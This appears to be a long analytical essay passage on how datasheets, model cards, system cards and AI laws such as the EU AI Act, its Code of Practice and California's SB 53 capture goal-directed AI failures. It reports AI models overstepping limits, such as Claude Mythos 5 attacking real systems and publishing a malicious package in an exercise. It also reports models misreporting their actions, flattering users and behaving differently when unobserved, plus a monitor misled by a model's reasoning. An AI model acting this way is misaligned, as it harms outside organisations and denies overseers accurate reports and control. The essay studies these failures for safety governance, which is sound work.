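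Eleven of the engineers also received a datasheet, the dataset equivalent of a model card. Its questions follow seven stages in a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Boyd had filled in the answers, acknowledging that the photographs came mostly from white men and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to this use. The answers did not cover two other problems that Boyd had planted in the assignment: shoppers' privacy, and punishing people for crimes that software predicts.

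Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without being asked, compared with four of the 12 without one. If the datasheet had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 15% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak.

The recordings show more clearly how the datasheet could help. One engineer read the whole document in order, joking about how little of it mattered, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Somebody had been required to fill in that field, and reading the answer changed what this engineer was thinking about.

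Another engineer found it slightly reassuring that the datasheet existed, because it suggested that somebody had already discussed the concerns. This engineer still read it critically and spent longer on the ethical problems than anyone else, but a busier reader might have felt reassured and not read it closely.

By the end of the interview, in which Boyd's questions became steadily more direct, all but one of the 23 engineers had named an ethical problem, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. The engineer who spotted the most problems had no datasheet. Boyd suggests that some people without one may have noticed problems but thought them irrelevant to the task. The study took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

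People who have to write the answers seem to get less out of the questions than Boyd's engineers, who read answers somebody else had prepared. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, asked 14 people at a large technology company to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had used recently. The participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once.

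One question was whether there were tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. Five participants answered with some version of "no", and others mentioned only uses that company policy or regulations prohibited. When asked what might affect future uses, one participant replied that they couldn't predict the future. Another wanted to record only the approved uses and objected to speculating about harm, because any data could be abused.

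Participants had practical reasons for brief answers. One told the interviewers, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Some found the questions thought-provoking, and one began applying them to other datasets. Heger and colleagues did not intend the study as a test of datasheets, and they gave participants all the questions in a single document without the usual advice about when to answer each one. But engineers probably receive many real forms in much the same way.

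Bhat and colleagues tested their tool, DocML, which prompts developers while they work. It displays the sections of a model card beside the developer's code, explains each one, links to good examples, and warns the developer if any section is still empty at the end. Sixteen people had to choose a model, then modify it, updating its card as they went, and half of them had the tool.

Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. Two noted that the model used race and ethnicity, and the third also discussed how the model might affect two particular groups. With so few people, chance alone would produce a result this favourable to the tool about one time in ten.

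The extra attention to ethics may have displaced other content. People with DocML tended to add fewer new sections in the time available, while those without it wrote more about how the model performed. The researchers also planted three factual errors in the card. The group with the tool corrected nine in total and the other group ten, so DocML changed what people wrote about but didn't make them noticeably better or worse at finding mistakes. Bhat and colleagues warn that laboratory studies are poorly suited to testing such nudges, because everyone in the study had just heard about model cards.

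RiskRAG drafts the risk section of a model card. It retrieves risks from 2,672 existing cards and 649 real incidents, arranges them by likely use, and suggests ways to reduce them. Rao and colleagues asked 50 developers to compare its report with an ordinary model card for a hiring system, and 74% preferred the report. They then had 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals choose between two models for media industry tasks. With RiskRAG reports, people gave better arguments for their choice and decided more cautiously.

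This is the largest of these studies, but it measured how people used a list of risks, not whether they noticed a risk missing from it. Because the tool draws on incidents, it should help with fraud and other misuse that developers rarely mention. It would be much less able to suggest a danger that no developer has described and no journalist has reported. If developers accept its drafts without much thought, their cards could also become fuller without the developers noticing any more than before.

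### System cards and findings without a heading

System cards can be much longer than model cards, and the company largely chooses the chapters. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is about 120 pages long. It has chapters on safeguards against harmful requests, models that act on a computer, alignment, the possible welfare of the model, and reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. The final chapter covers dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. The chapters on alignment and reward hacking deal directly with goal-directed failure, which has no heading on an ordinary model card.

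Anthropic's researchers made one of the card's strangest findings by letting two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other without a task and reading the results, not by working through a list of risks. The conversations usually drifted towards gratitude and spiritual themes, although nobody had deliberately trained the model to do this. The researchers reported this in the chapter on welfare. The behaviour seems harmless, but the same method could reveal a more dangerous habit.

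Such observations help only if the company acts on them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The update had done well in OpenAI's routine tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for flattery, and OpenAI released the update anyway. Like the clinic group that "parked" its concern about patients' understanding, the testers had noticed something the process did not cover. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers' remarks.

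## How AI laws and codes choose which risks must be reported

Developers largely choose which dangers to describe in a model card or system card. AI laws and codes limit that choice by naming risks that developers must assess or by specifying how to search for them. Recent rules for the most advanced models name goal-directed failure, contrary to the view that mandated forms hide it, though rules that treat AI as an ordinary product mostly don't.

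| Rules | Who follows them | Dangers they name | Search for other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers of the most advanced models, if they sign | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Other large-scale risks specific to the most capable models |
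| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Help with weapons, serious crimes without human oversight, a model evading control | None required |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments that automate decisions | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment | None beyond the set questions |

### Product rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists late technical standards among the reasons compliance is harder than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products.

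*Article 9* of the EU AI Act requires a provider, as part of its risk management process, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. The provider must also evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse and any that emerge once the system is in use, and take measures against the risks it has identified.

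Article 9 does not limit the search for risks to broken parts. A recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, mentions risks from the interaction between a system and its surroundings. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Suppose most banks in a country license similar credit-scoring tools, so an applicant turned down by one bank is turned down everywhere. No single provider could easily prevent this through design, so each could leave it out of its analysis.

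The provider then writes up the system under the headings in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. The entries include the system's intended purpose and "what the system is designed to optimise for". A careful reader could compare the two and notice, for example, that a company intends its software to find good employees but designed it to predict whom past managers chose to interview. An FMEA worksheet has no column that would prompt this comparison.

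However, the Annex doesn't require anyone to make the comparison, and training can also produce a system that pursues a goal its designers didn't choose. The closest heading for that problem is "foreseeable unintended outcomes", which helps only if the provider foresees it. Providers can therefore report a goal-directed failure under these rules, but the rules don't name that kind of failure.

Smaller companies may get a shorter form. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must create a simplified version of the technical documentation, which inspection bodies must accept. If its drafters cut the entry on optimisation to save space, they would remove one of the few prompts to consider whether the objective is wrong. The Commission could also improve the full version, since the European Commission's *Article 11*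 says it may amend Annex IV to keep up with technical progress.

### Two forms for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have their own rules. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that these rules have applied since 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines, which followed a year later. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. It includes two forms that cover very different information.

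The first is the Model Documentation Form, which the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced to record the necessary information in one place. It follows an annex to the Act that begins with the tasks a model is intended to perform (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*). The final form also covers the model's size, licence, training data, computing power and energy use, and how the developer detects unsuitable or biased data. It has no section on what the finished model might do wrong, so a developer could complete it accurately without reporting that the model deceives its users.

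The second form, the Safety and Security Model Report, is much closer to a safety analysis. It applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the report must include:

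- the principles the company intends the model to follow, and how the model should rank conflicting instructions
- the model's capabilities and its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail
- how the company searched for risks, and the results of all relevant tests

A goal-directed failure fits naturally in the first two entries, because a reader can compare what the company wanted with how the model behaves. The third entry resembles the defeaters in a safety case, since the company must state in advance what would undermine its argument.

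The company must also supply at least five random samples from each relevant test. If a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, five samples have only about a 5% chance of including an example. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the company to include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Officials at the EU's AI Office can also ask for more samples, though they would need a reason to ask.

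### How open is the search for other risks?

A company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks, however unlikely it thinks they are, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One is loss of control, which according to the Code may emerge from misalignment with human intent, deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, or power-seeking. A company therefore can't overlook this risk the way the students with the shortened car diagram overlooked the ignition.

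The company must also look for other systemic risks, in three steps. First, it lists candidates under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to mental health, concentration of power, and harm to animals ("non-human welfare"). The company must consider incidents, near misses, and information from the AI Office.

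Second, it considers the type and possible causes of each candidate risk. The Code gives non-exhaustive lists of 14 capabilities, ten propensities and 13 other sources of risk. Several entries concern interaction failures, such as AI systems colluding, coordinating badly or coming into conflict.

Third, the company decides which candidates count as systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. This step can narrow a broad search. For example, a company could list flattery, which OpenAI's testers half-noticed in GPT-4o, as a danger to mental health in the first step, then drop it in the third because weaker models also flatter people. Another company could keep it by arguing that a more capable model flatters more persuasively.

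The AI Office can challenge a poor decision, because the Model Report describes the search and the company must keep a record of its key decisions. But the report has no specific entry for risks that the company considered and rejected. Adding one would take little work and would keep those concerns on record.

Later requirements are also stricter for the four named risks. For each, a company must define measurable levels of risk, or tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A company could therefore find it easier to concentrate on the four. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example safety framework for a hypothetical developer. The framework calls the four risks "primary" and treats the rest as additional. That is a reasonable reading of the Code, but companies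 that copy the layout may give the additional risks less thought.

The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour as part of analysing each risk the company has already identified. A tester studying cyberattacks who sees something strange might therefore have to take it back to the identification step, which the Code allows companies to repeat. The search is fairly open on paper, more so than in the other forms compared here, but the company controls the step that determines how many of the findings are kept.

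Even for loss of control, a company could satisfy part of the Code without learning much about a model's goals. It must define its tiers by capabilities, but including propensities is optional. A tier could therefore begin when a model can carry out AI research alone, whether or not the model tends to resist correction. Tiers defined this way have the same weakness as an inability argument in a safety case.

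### California's list and Canada's questionnaire

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers' safety frameworks to cover catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes such harm only when it results from a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

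The last route is close to a definition of goal-directed failure, and two other duties in the law also address misdirected goals. Developers must consider models they use only inside the company, including the danger that such a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

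Unlike the Code, California's law doesn't require developers to search for kinds of catastrophe beyond those it lists. A model that manipulated voters would fall under one of the Code's four named risks but might fit none of California's three routes. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up through thousands of small events, which is how some interaction failures develop. Developers can cover more than the law requires, but they have no legal reason to.

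Carlucci and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code defines loss of control precisely enough for officials to oversee it consistently. Researchers use the term for anything from a temporary departure from intended behaviour to a permanent loss of human oversight, so two companies could both assess "loss of control" but examine quite different dangers.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a mostly multiple-choice form, so it limits the answers as well as the questions. Federal departments complete it before they use software to make or support decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. Each answer earns points, and the total puts the project at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a human making the final decision.

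The questions include whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it will be difficult to explain, how long the effects of a decision last, and whether anyone can reverse them. They are useful to an official who has never thought about automation. But a department could answer every question truthfully without revealing that software meant to identify people in need had instead learned to identify people who fill in forms well.

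The scoring has a weakness similar to that of the risk priority number. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards can take 15% off its impact score. For example, a project with 55% of the maximum impact score would drop to about 47%, which moves it from level III to level II. The reduction is the same whether or not the safeguards address the project's worst danger. Many of the points are for having a documented process, such as one for testing data for bias, so a department could earn them through symbolic compliance.

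Comparing the four regimes suggests it is too general to claim that templates omit goal-directed failure. Canada's questionnaire does omit it, and so, in part, do the EU's product rules, whose drafters were thinking about software that makes decisions for a stated purpose. The drafters of the frontier rules were worried about misdirected goals and included them. A form with fixed headings can cover this danger if its drafters already have it in mind.

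### A named risk that nobody measures

A company can name loss of control in a report and still have little evidence about it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps by checking what popular AI tests measure. It sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into 13 capabilities and nine propensities based on the Code. The final Code has one more of each.

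There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first compared its labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. Agreement was good, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A question could count towards more than one category.

| What the question tests | Number of questions |
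|---|---|
| Making things up ("hallucination") | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Cyberattack skills | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Pursuing its own goals or seeking power | 15 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
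| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Coordinating badly or in conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

The largest benchmark would dominate a simple count, so Prandi and colleagues also averaged each category's share across the six benchmarks. Hallucination still ranked first, averaging 61.6% of the relevant questions, followed by unreliable performance at 31.2%.

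The researchers then grouped the categories under the Code's four named risks. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2% of the benchmark questions, dangerous weapons for 1.7%, cyberattacks for 0.8% and loss of control for 0.4%. The gap between manipulation and loss of control is misleading, because the researchers counted every question about hallucination or bias as a question about manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested manipulation, persuasion or deception directly. On that narrower count, manipulation received about as little coverage as loss of control.

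The figure for loss of control is also too high. Of its 844 questions, 813 came from the misalignment category, and the researchers found that most of these test knowledge of ethical theories. A model that can explain Kant's ethics might still resist being switched off. Excluding the misalignment category leaves 31 questions, or about one in 6,300.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. Gemini assigned exactly 1,852 questions from one benchmark, an exam written by experts, to both hallucination and a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It may have given a large block of questions the same labels regardless of their content. The rough pattern is more reliable than the individual counts.

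The zeros are less surprising than they look, because a written exam is a poor way to test whether a model evades oversight. A tester has to give the model a task, some tools and a supervisor it could deceive. Prandi and colleagues also left out tests that companies were already using. Their six benchmarks did not include SecureBio's biology tests, which their survey lists as in use at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the 17 questions on dangerous weapons understate what the two companies measured. The researchers conclude only that public benchmarks are not enough on their own, which their evidence supports.

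Practical tests already covered some of the empty categories. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared AI systems with human experts on research tasks, and in April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute released RepliBench, which tests skills a model would need to copy itself. Since the study, OpenAI and Apollo Research have published tests for scheming, in September 2025, and Anthropic released Petri a month later. In Petri, one AI system tests another in simulated conversations and tasks, and a third scores the tested system's behaviour for signs of deception or power-seeking. These newer tests come much closer to measuring loss of control, although a model that recognises a simulation may behave better than it otherwise would.

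Under the Code, a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one, which relieves it of some duties, if the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise or know of any important difference between the models. These conditions are sensible, but an official can't learn anything about oversight from equal scores on a test that has no questions about it.

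### Fixed fields or a duty to achieve a result

Regulators disagree about how much of this to specify in advance. They can prescribe fields, tests and thresholds, or set an outcome, such as acceptable risk, and let each company show how it meets that outcome. In 2003, the policy scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described a third approach, management-based regulation, which requires a company to analyse its own dangers and plan for them. The Code mostly takes this approach, because it prescribes the steps of an analysis and leaves much of the content to the company.

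People who have to apply the rules often want more detail. Danish Standards says standards are meant to make it easier to turn legal requirements into concrete processes. Carlucci and colleagues want companies to disclose specific details that are now missing about how they govern their models, so that outsiders can check them. An official can see at once whether a required number is missing, and can compare reported numbers across companies.

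A prescribed number can also become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code's chairs wrote that only a handful of models exceeded this threshold when the Act passed, but cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. A fixed measure can also misdirect effort, as New York's Local Law 144 does by letting an auditor ignore differences among the highest scorers.

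Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argued in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that regulators of advanced AI should begin mainly with high-level principles, supervise companies closely, and add specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. Anderljung later became one of the Code's vice-chairs. The Code's third draft contained no numerical performance indicators, and its drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version. The final Code also recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety. Britain's military aviation regulator similarly refused to provide a model safety case for people to fill in.

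Flexible duties are hard to check because an official can't tell from a completed heading whether a company's testing was "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art". The official has to understand the model well enough to disagree with the company. The chairs therefore asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 people in total to implement the Act. They also warned that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments. Without staff who understand the models, a company could satisfy a flexible duty just by writing persuasively.

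How much a regulator should prescribe depends largely on how well people understand the danger. A regulator can reasonably prescribe how to calculate a selection rate, because the calculation will mean the same thing next year. There is no agreed measure of whether a model would resist correction, so a compulsory test could lock in an early and perhaps poor idea. The regulator could still require companies to report the facts needed to check their reasoning, such as how they ran each test and which risks they rejected, and leave the choice of test open for now.

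The chairs proposed reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with guidance in between and emergency updates in rare cases. In July 2025, they cited OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the market. Newer models had overtaken all three well before the first two-year review would be due, so the guidance between reviews may matter more than the reviews.

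## Failures without a broken part: interactions and misdirected goals

Lawmakers can name loss of control in a statute, but someone at the company still has to work out how a particular model might pursue the wrong objective. A group of incidents in 2026 shows how hard that is. Anthropic investigated them in detail in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September.

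### Models that left their exercise

Before it releases a Claude model, Anthropic tests how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model must break into a practice machine and find hidden information. All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

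Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the repository removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. Through one of them, the model got into a company's live database. Early in the run, it had written that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided the internet was probably simulated and carried on.

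Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as people want. The open connection was an obvious fault, and the models had mostly written that their surroundings were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

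Its experiments gave it good reason to reconsider. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for only about 1% during the incident. The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding hints that the internet was real. The hints raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the exercise in roughly 45% of reruns with or without them. It abandoned its route to publishing the package only when the data included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet.

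Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 had a goal beyond the exercise. But the people who set the exercise wanted the model to find the information without harming outsiders, and it pursued only the information. This is a goal-directed failure in a limited sense, far from the takeovers people often associate with the idea. The prompts also omitted part of the intended objective by not specifying which systems were off limits.

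The open connection complicates the case because the test environment was itself a broken part. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber testing, most by Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

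### Why a misdirected goal is hard to list

An engineer can check a relay against its specification but cannot do the same for a model's objective, because it emerges from training. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. One possible contributor is that many training tasks take place in simulations, which may make a model more inclined to assume it is in one.

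Another factor was Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The other version lacked these exercises but had learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions, and staff found it much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. An analyst filling in a "cause" column at the time would have had little reason to mention their absence.

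The behaviour can also look like success. A model that keeps trying new methods until it finds the hidden information is doing well at the exercise, and customers may want the same persistence from a programming assistant. This persistence becomes a problem only when the model tries a method it should not use.

Good behaviour can be misleading too. In one of the incidents, an internal research model stopped after it identified its target as real, and Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign in its July account. When the researchers later reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

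A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5 treated harmful actions as acceptable because it had decided that its surroundings were not real. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the incident, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so the researchers can't tell from these runs how often the models would cause harm in reality.

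### The same incident in four formats

The four entries below are the author's own exercise, not the work of Anthropic or its testing partner. Every format looks better in hindsight, because anyone who knows what happened can find a place in the format to record it.

An FMEA team would probably need two rows, shown here as columns:

| Field | Test environment | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Keep the exercise off the internet | Find the hidden information |
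| Failure mode | Connection left open | Attacks a system outside the exercise |
| Cause | Configuration mistake | Treats a real system as simulated |
| Effect | The model can reach real organisations | Unauthorised access to an organisation's data |
| Existing protection | The model keeps to the exercise | The environment has no internet access |
| Action | Check every connection before the test | Train the model to stop when it is unsure |

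The entry for the environment is good, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The entry for the model is harder to write, because if the model's function is to find the hidden information, the obvious failure is not finding it.

Each entry also relies on the other for protection. Either fault looks harmless as long as the other protection works, as with the thermostat and safety valve on Mohr's pressure cooker.

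The team would also struggle to score occurrence. In its July review, Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but we don't know how many of those runs put the model in a similar position. In the later simulation, the figure for Mythos 5 was 82%, but the simulation was designed to provoke such access. The two figures would lead to scores near opposite ends of the scale. The cause is also uncertain. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it mistook them for simulated ones, the researchers' hints should have made it more cautious, but they made no clear difference to its behaviour.

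In a safety case, the top claim might be that the exercise cannot harm anyone outside it. The author would have to support this with evidence for two narrower claims, that the environment is isolated and that the model would stop if it reached a real system. If a reviewer had asked for proof of isolation, somebody might have tested the connection.

The claim about the model would have been harder to challenge, because Anthropic could cite alignment tests on which Mythos 5 had scored about as well as an earlier model. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. The diagram would not have shown that this test was missing. An author could also word the claim so that it was true but useless. "The model does not attack systems it believes are real" is consistent with most of what Mythos 5 wrote,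 yet 15 outside systems installed its package.

In a model card's limitations section, the developer could warn that the model may harm real systems during cybersecurity exercises if it concludes that those systems are simulated. The developer could also list such exercises on any internet-connected machine as out of scope. These warnings would help the next tester, but the developer could write them only after discovering the problem. The organisations at risk would also have no reason to read the card of a model they weren't using.

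Anthropic had described milder forms of this behaviour in earlier system cards, including a model that called price fixing unethical during a business exercise, then generated a justification for it and fixed prices. A reader could hardly have predicted from these descriptions that a model would publish malware.

An STPA analyst would draw Anthropic and its partner at the top, the model below them, and the systems it can act on at the bottom. The analyst would ask when it would be unsafe *not* to give a command, which leads fairly directly to the case where nobody stops a run after the model reaches an outside system. The analyst would also find plenty of missing feedback. Anthropic discovered the incidents by reviewing old transcripts, and the two organisations it had made contact with by July had not noticed anything. The diagram also makes it easier to see that Anthropic, its partner and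 the model were all wrong about the same connection. The companies were wrong because of a misunderstanding between them.

STPA is less helpful with the model's own decisions. Analysts often trace an unsafe command to a controller's false picture of the situation, and the natural remedy is better feedback, but Mythos 5 already had a great deal of feedback. STPA also lets the analyst enter a flaw in how the model makes decisions, but the analyst would need to know that the model tends to interpret evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic learned this only from experiments after the event.

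### Analysing the company around the model

Outsiders can study the people and controls around a model without knowing what objective it has learned. Carlucci and colleagues did this for a generic AI company that uses a coding agent to change its own software. They reconstructed the company's controls from public documents and examined them with three methods.

One of their methods treats a company's published plans as an early design and checks whether it is complete, which turned up about 50 gaps. The control actions with no named person or team responsible were reporting incidents, pausing a model, keeping access policies up to date and assessing catastrophic risk. The documents describe systems that enforce limits on what the agent may do, but not who sets them. They also name someone who can widen a model's deployment, but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. That gap would matter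 whatever was wrong with the model, because somebody has to be able to withdraw it.

Using STPA, Carlucci and colleagues identified the danger that safety staff might shut down the agent only after it has done damage, because the warning arrives late or approval takes too long. They questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with an agent that works quickly.

Recognising the danger was probably a bigger obstacle to monitoring Mythos 5 than speed. Its run lasted at least ten hours, and it published the package about three-quarters of the way through. Anthropic later gave the transcript to one of its automated monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it treated everything as simulated, based on the reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half.

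The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to find harm that builds up from ordinary variation in how people and systems work. For example, a company might grant more exceptions to its access rules, remove alerts that never find anything, and send more code to the same number of reviewers. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken every control. Carlucci and colleagues describe another pattern, in which a reviewer receives the agent's code together with its explanation and ends up checking whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. Anthropic's monitor made a similar mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's account of its surroundings. These are interaction failures because the harm can occur even if the model has no bad objective and every control works as designed.

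In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) tried to give safety staff a more systematic way to find such causes. They went through the elements of a control loop, from the controller's decision rules to its sensors and delays, and linked each one to features of AI that could make control fail. They turned the results into prompts and tried them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They point out that an AI system can be both a controller and something people control, and that it can create a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it.

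### What a control diagram can miss

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest scenarios, so the model, as well as the analysts' judgement, may have influenced their results. Their public sources describe how companies intend to work, whereas FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. The 50 gaps are therefore gaps in what companies publish. Only somebody with inside access could check whether, for instance, exceptions to access rules are accumulating.

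Barrett and colleagues restrict their framework to a simple control system. It does not yet fully cover groups of AI agents, systems that change their own training, or systems without a single controller. They also state that it does not try to address alignment. It could help a company keep control of a model with a bad objective, but not find out whether the model has one.

Another weakness of control diagrams is that an arrow marked "feedback" does not show whether the content of the feedback depends on its audience. This matters more for AI than for most machines, because a language model's reports can depend on who it expects to read them. When Anthropic interrupted Mythos 5 with questions about its actions, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers. The figure was 27% when the researchers told it that its operators would not see the answer, although Anthropic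 found no attempt to conceal evidence.

An analyst could deal with this by drawing the model as a controller with its own representation of its overseers, but STPA's standard questions about commands do not prompt this. FRAM has a related limit because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues note that this assumption would not hold for a model that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid monitoring.

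### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model had performed poorly on alignment tests and was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

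The same model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Anthropic had the same difficulty with Mythos 5, because the quality that made that model useful also made it dangerous.

The decision is good evidence that a company can find a goal-directed problem without a worksheet row for it. Testers can give a model tasks and notice that it behaves worse than the previous one, even if nobody has predicted which system it might reach or what harm it might do. A test can also block a model from use, even inside the company, as with the alignment evaluation OpenAI describes in its safety overview for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra.

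But people who design tests also have to choose what to include. By September, after a summer of incidents, OpenAI could be expected to look for dishonesty and unauthorised actions. Anthropic also ran alignment tests on Mythos 5 before its release, but they did not show how serious the problem was. The company has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

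Someone also has to decide what counts as too bad a result. Anthropic saw a small decline in the version of Mythos 5 it released and understandably took it for ordinary variation. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". A form could help by requiring the company to record, before testing, how large a decline would stop a release.

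### Could ordinary harms lose out?

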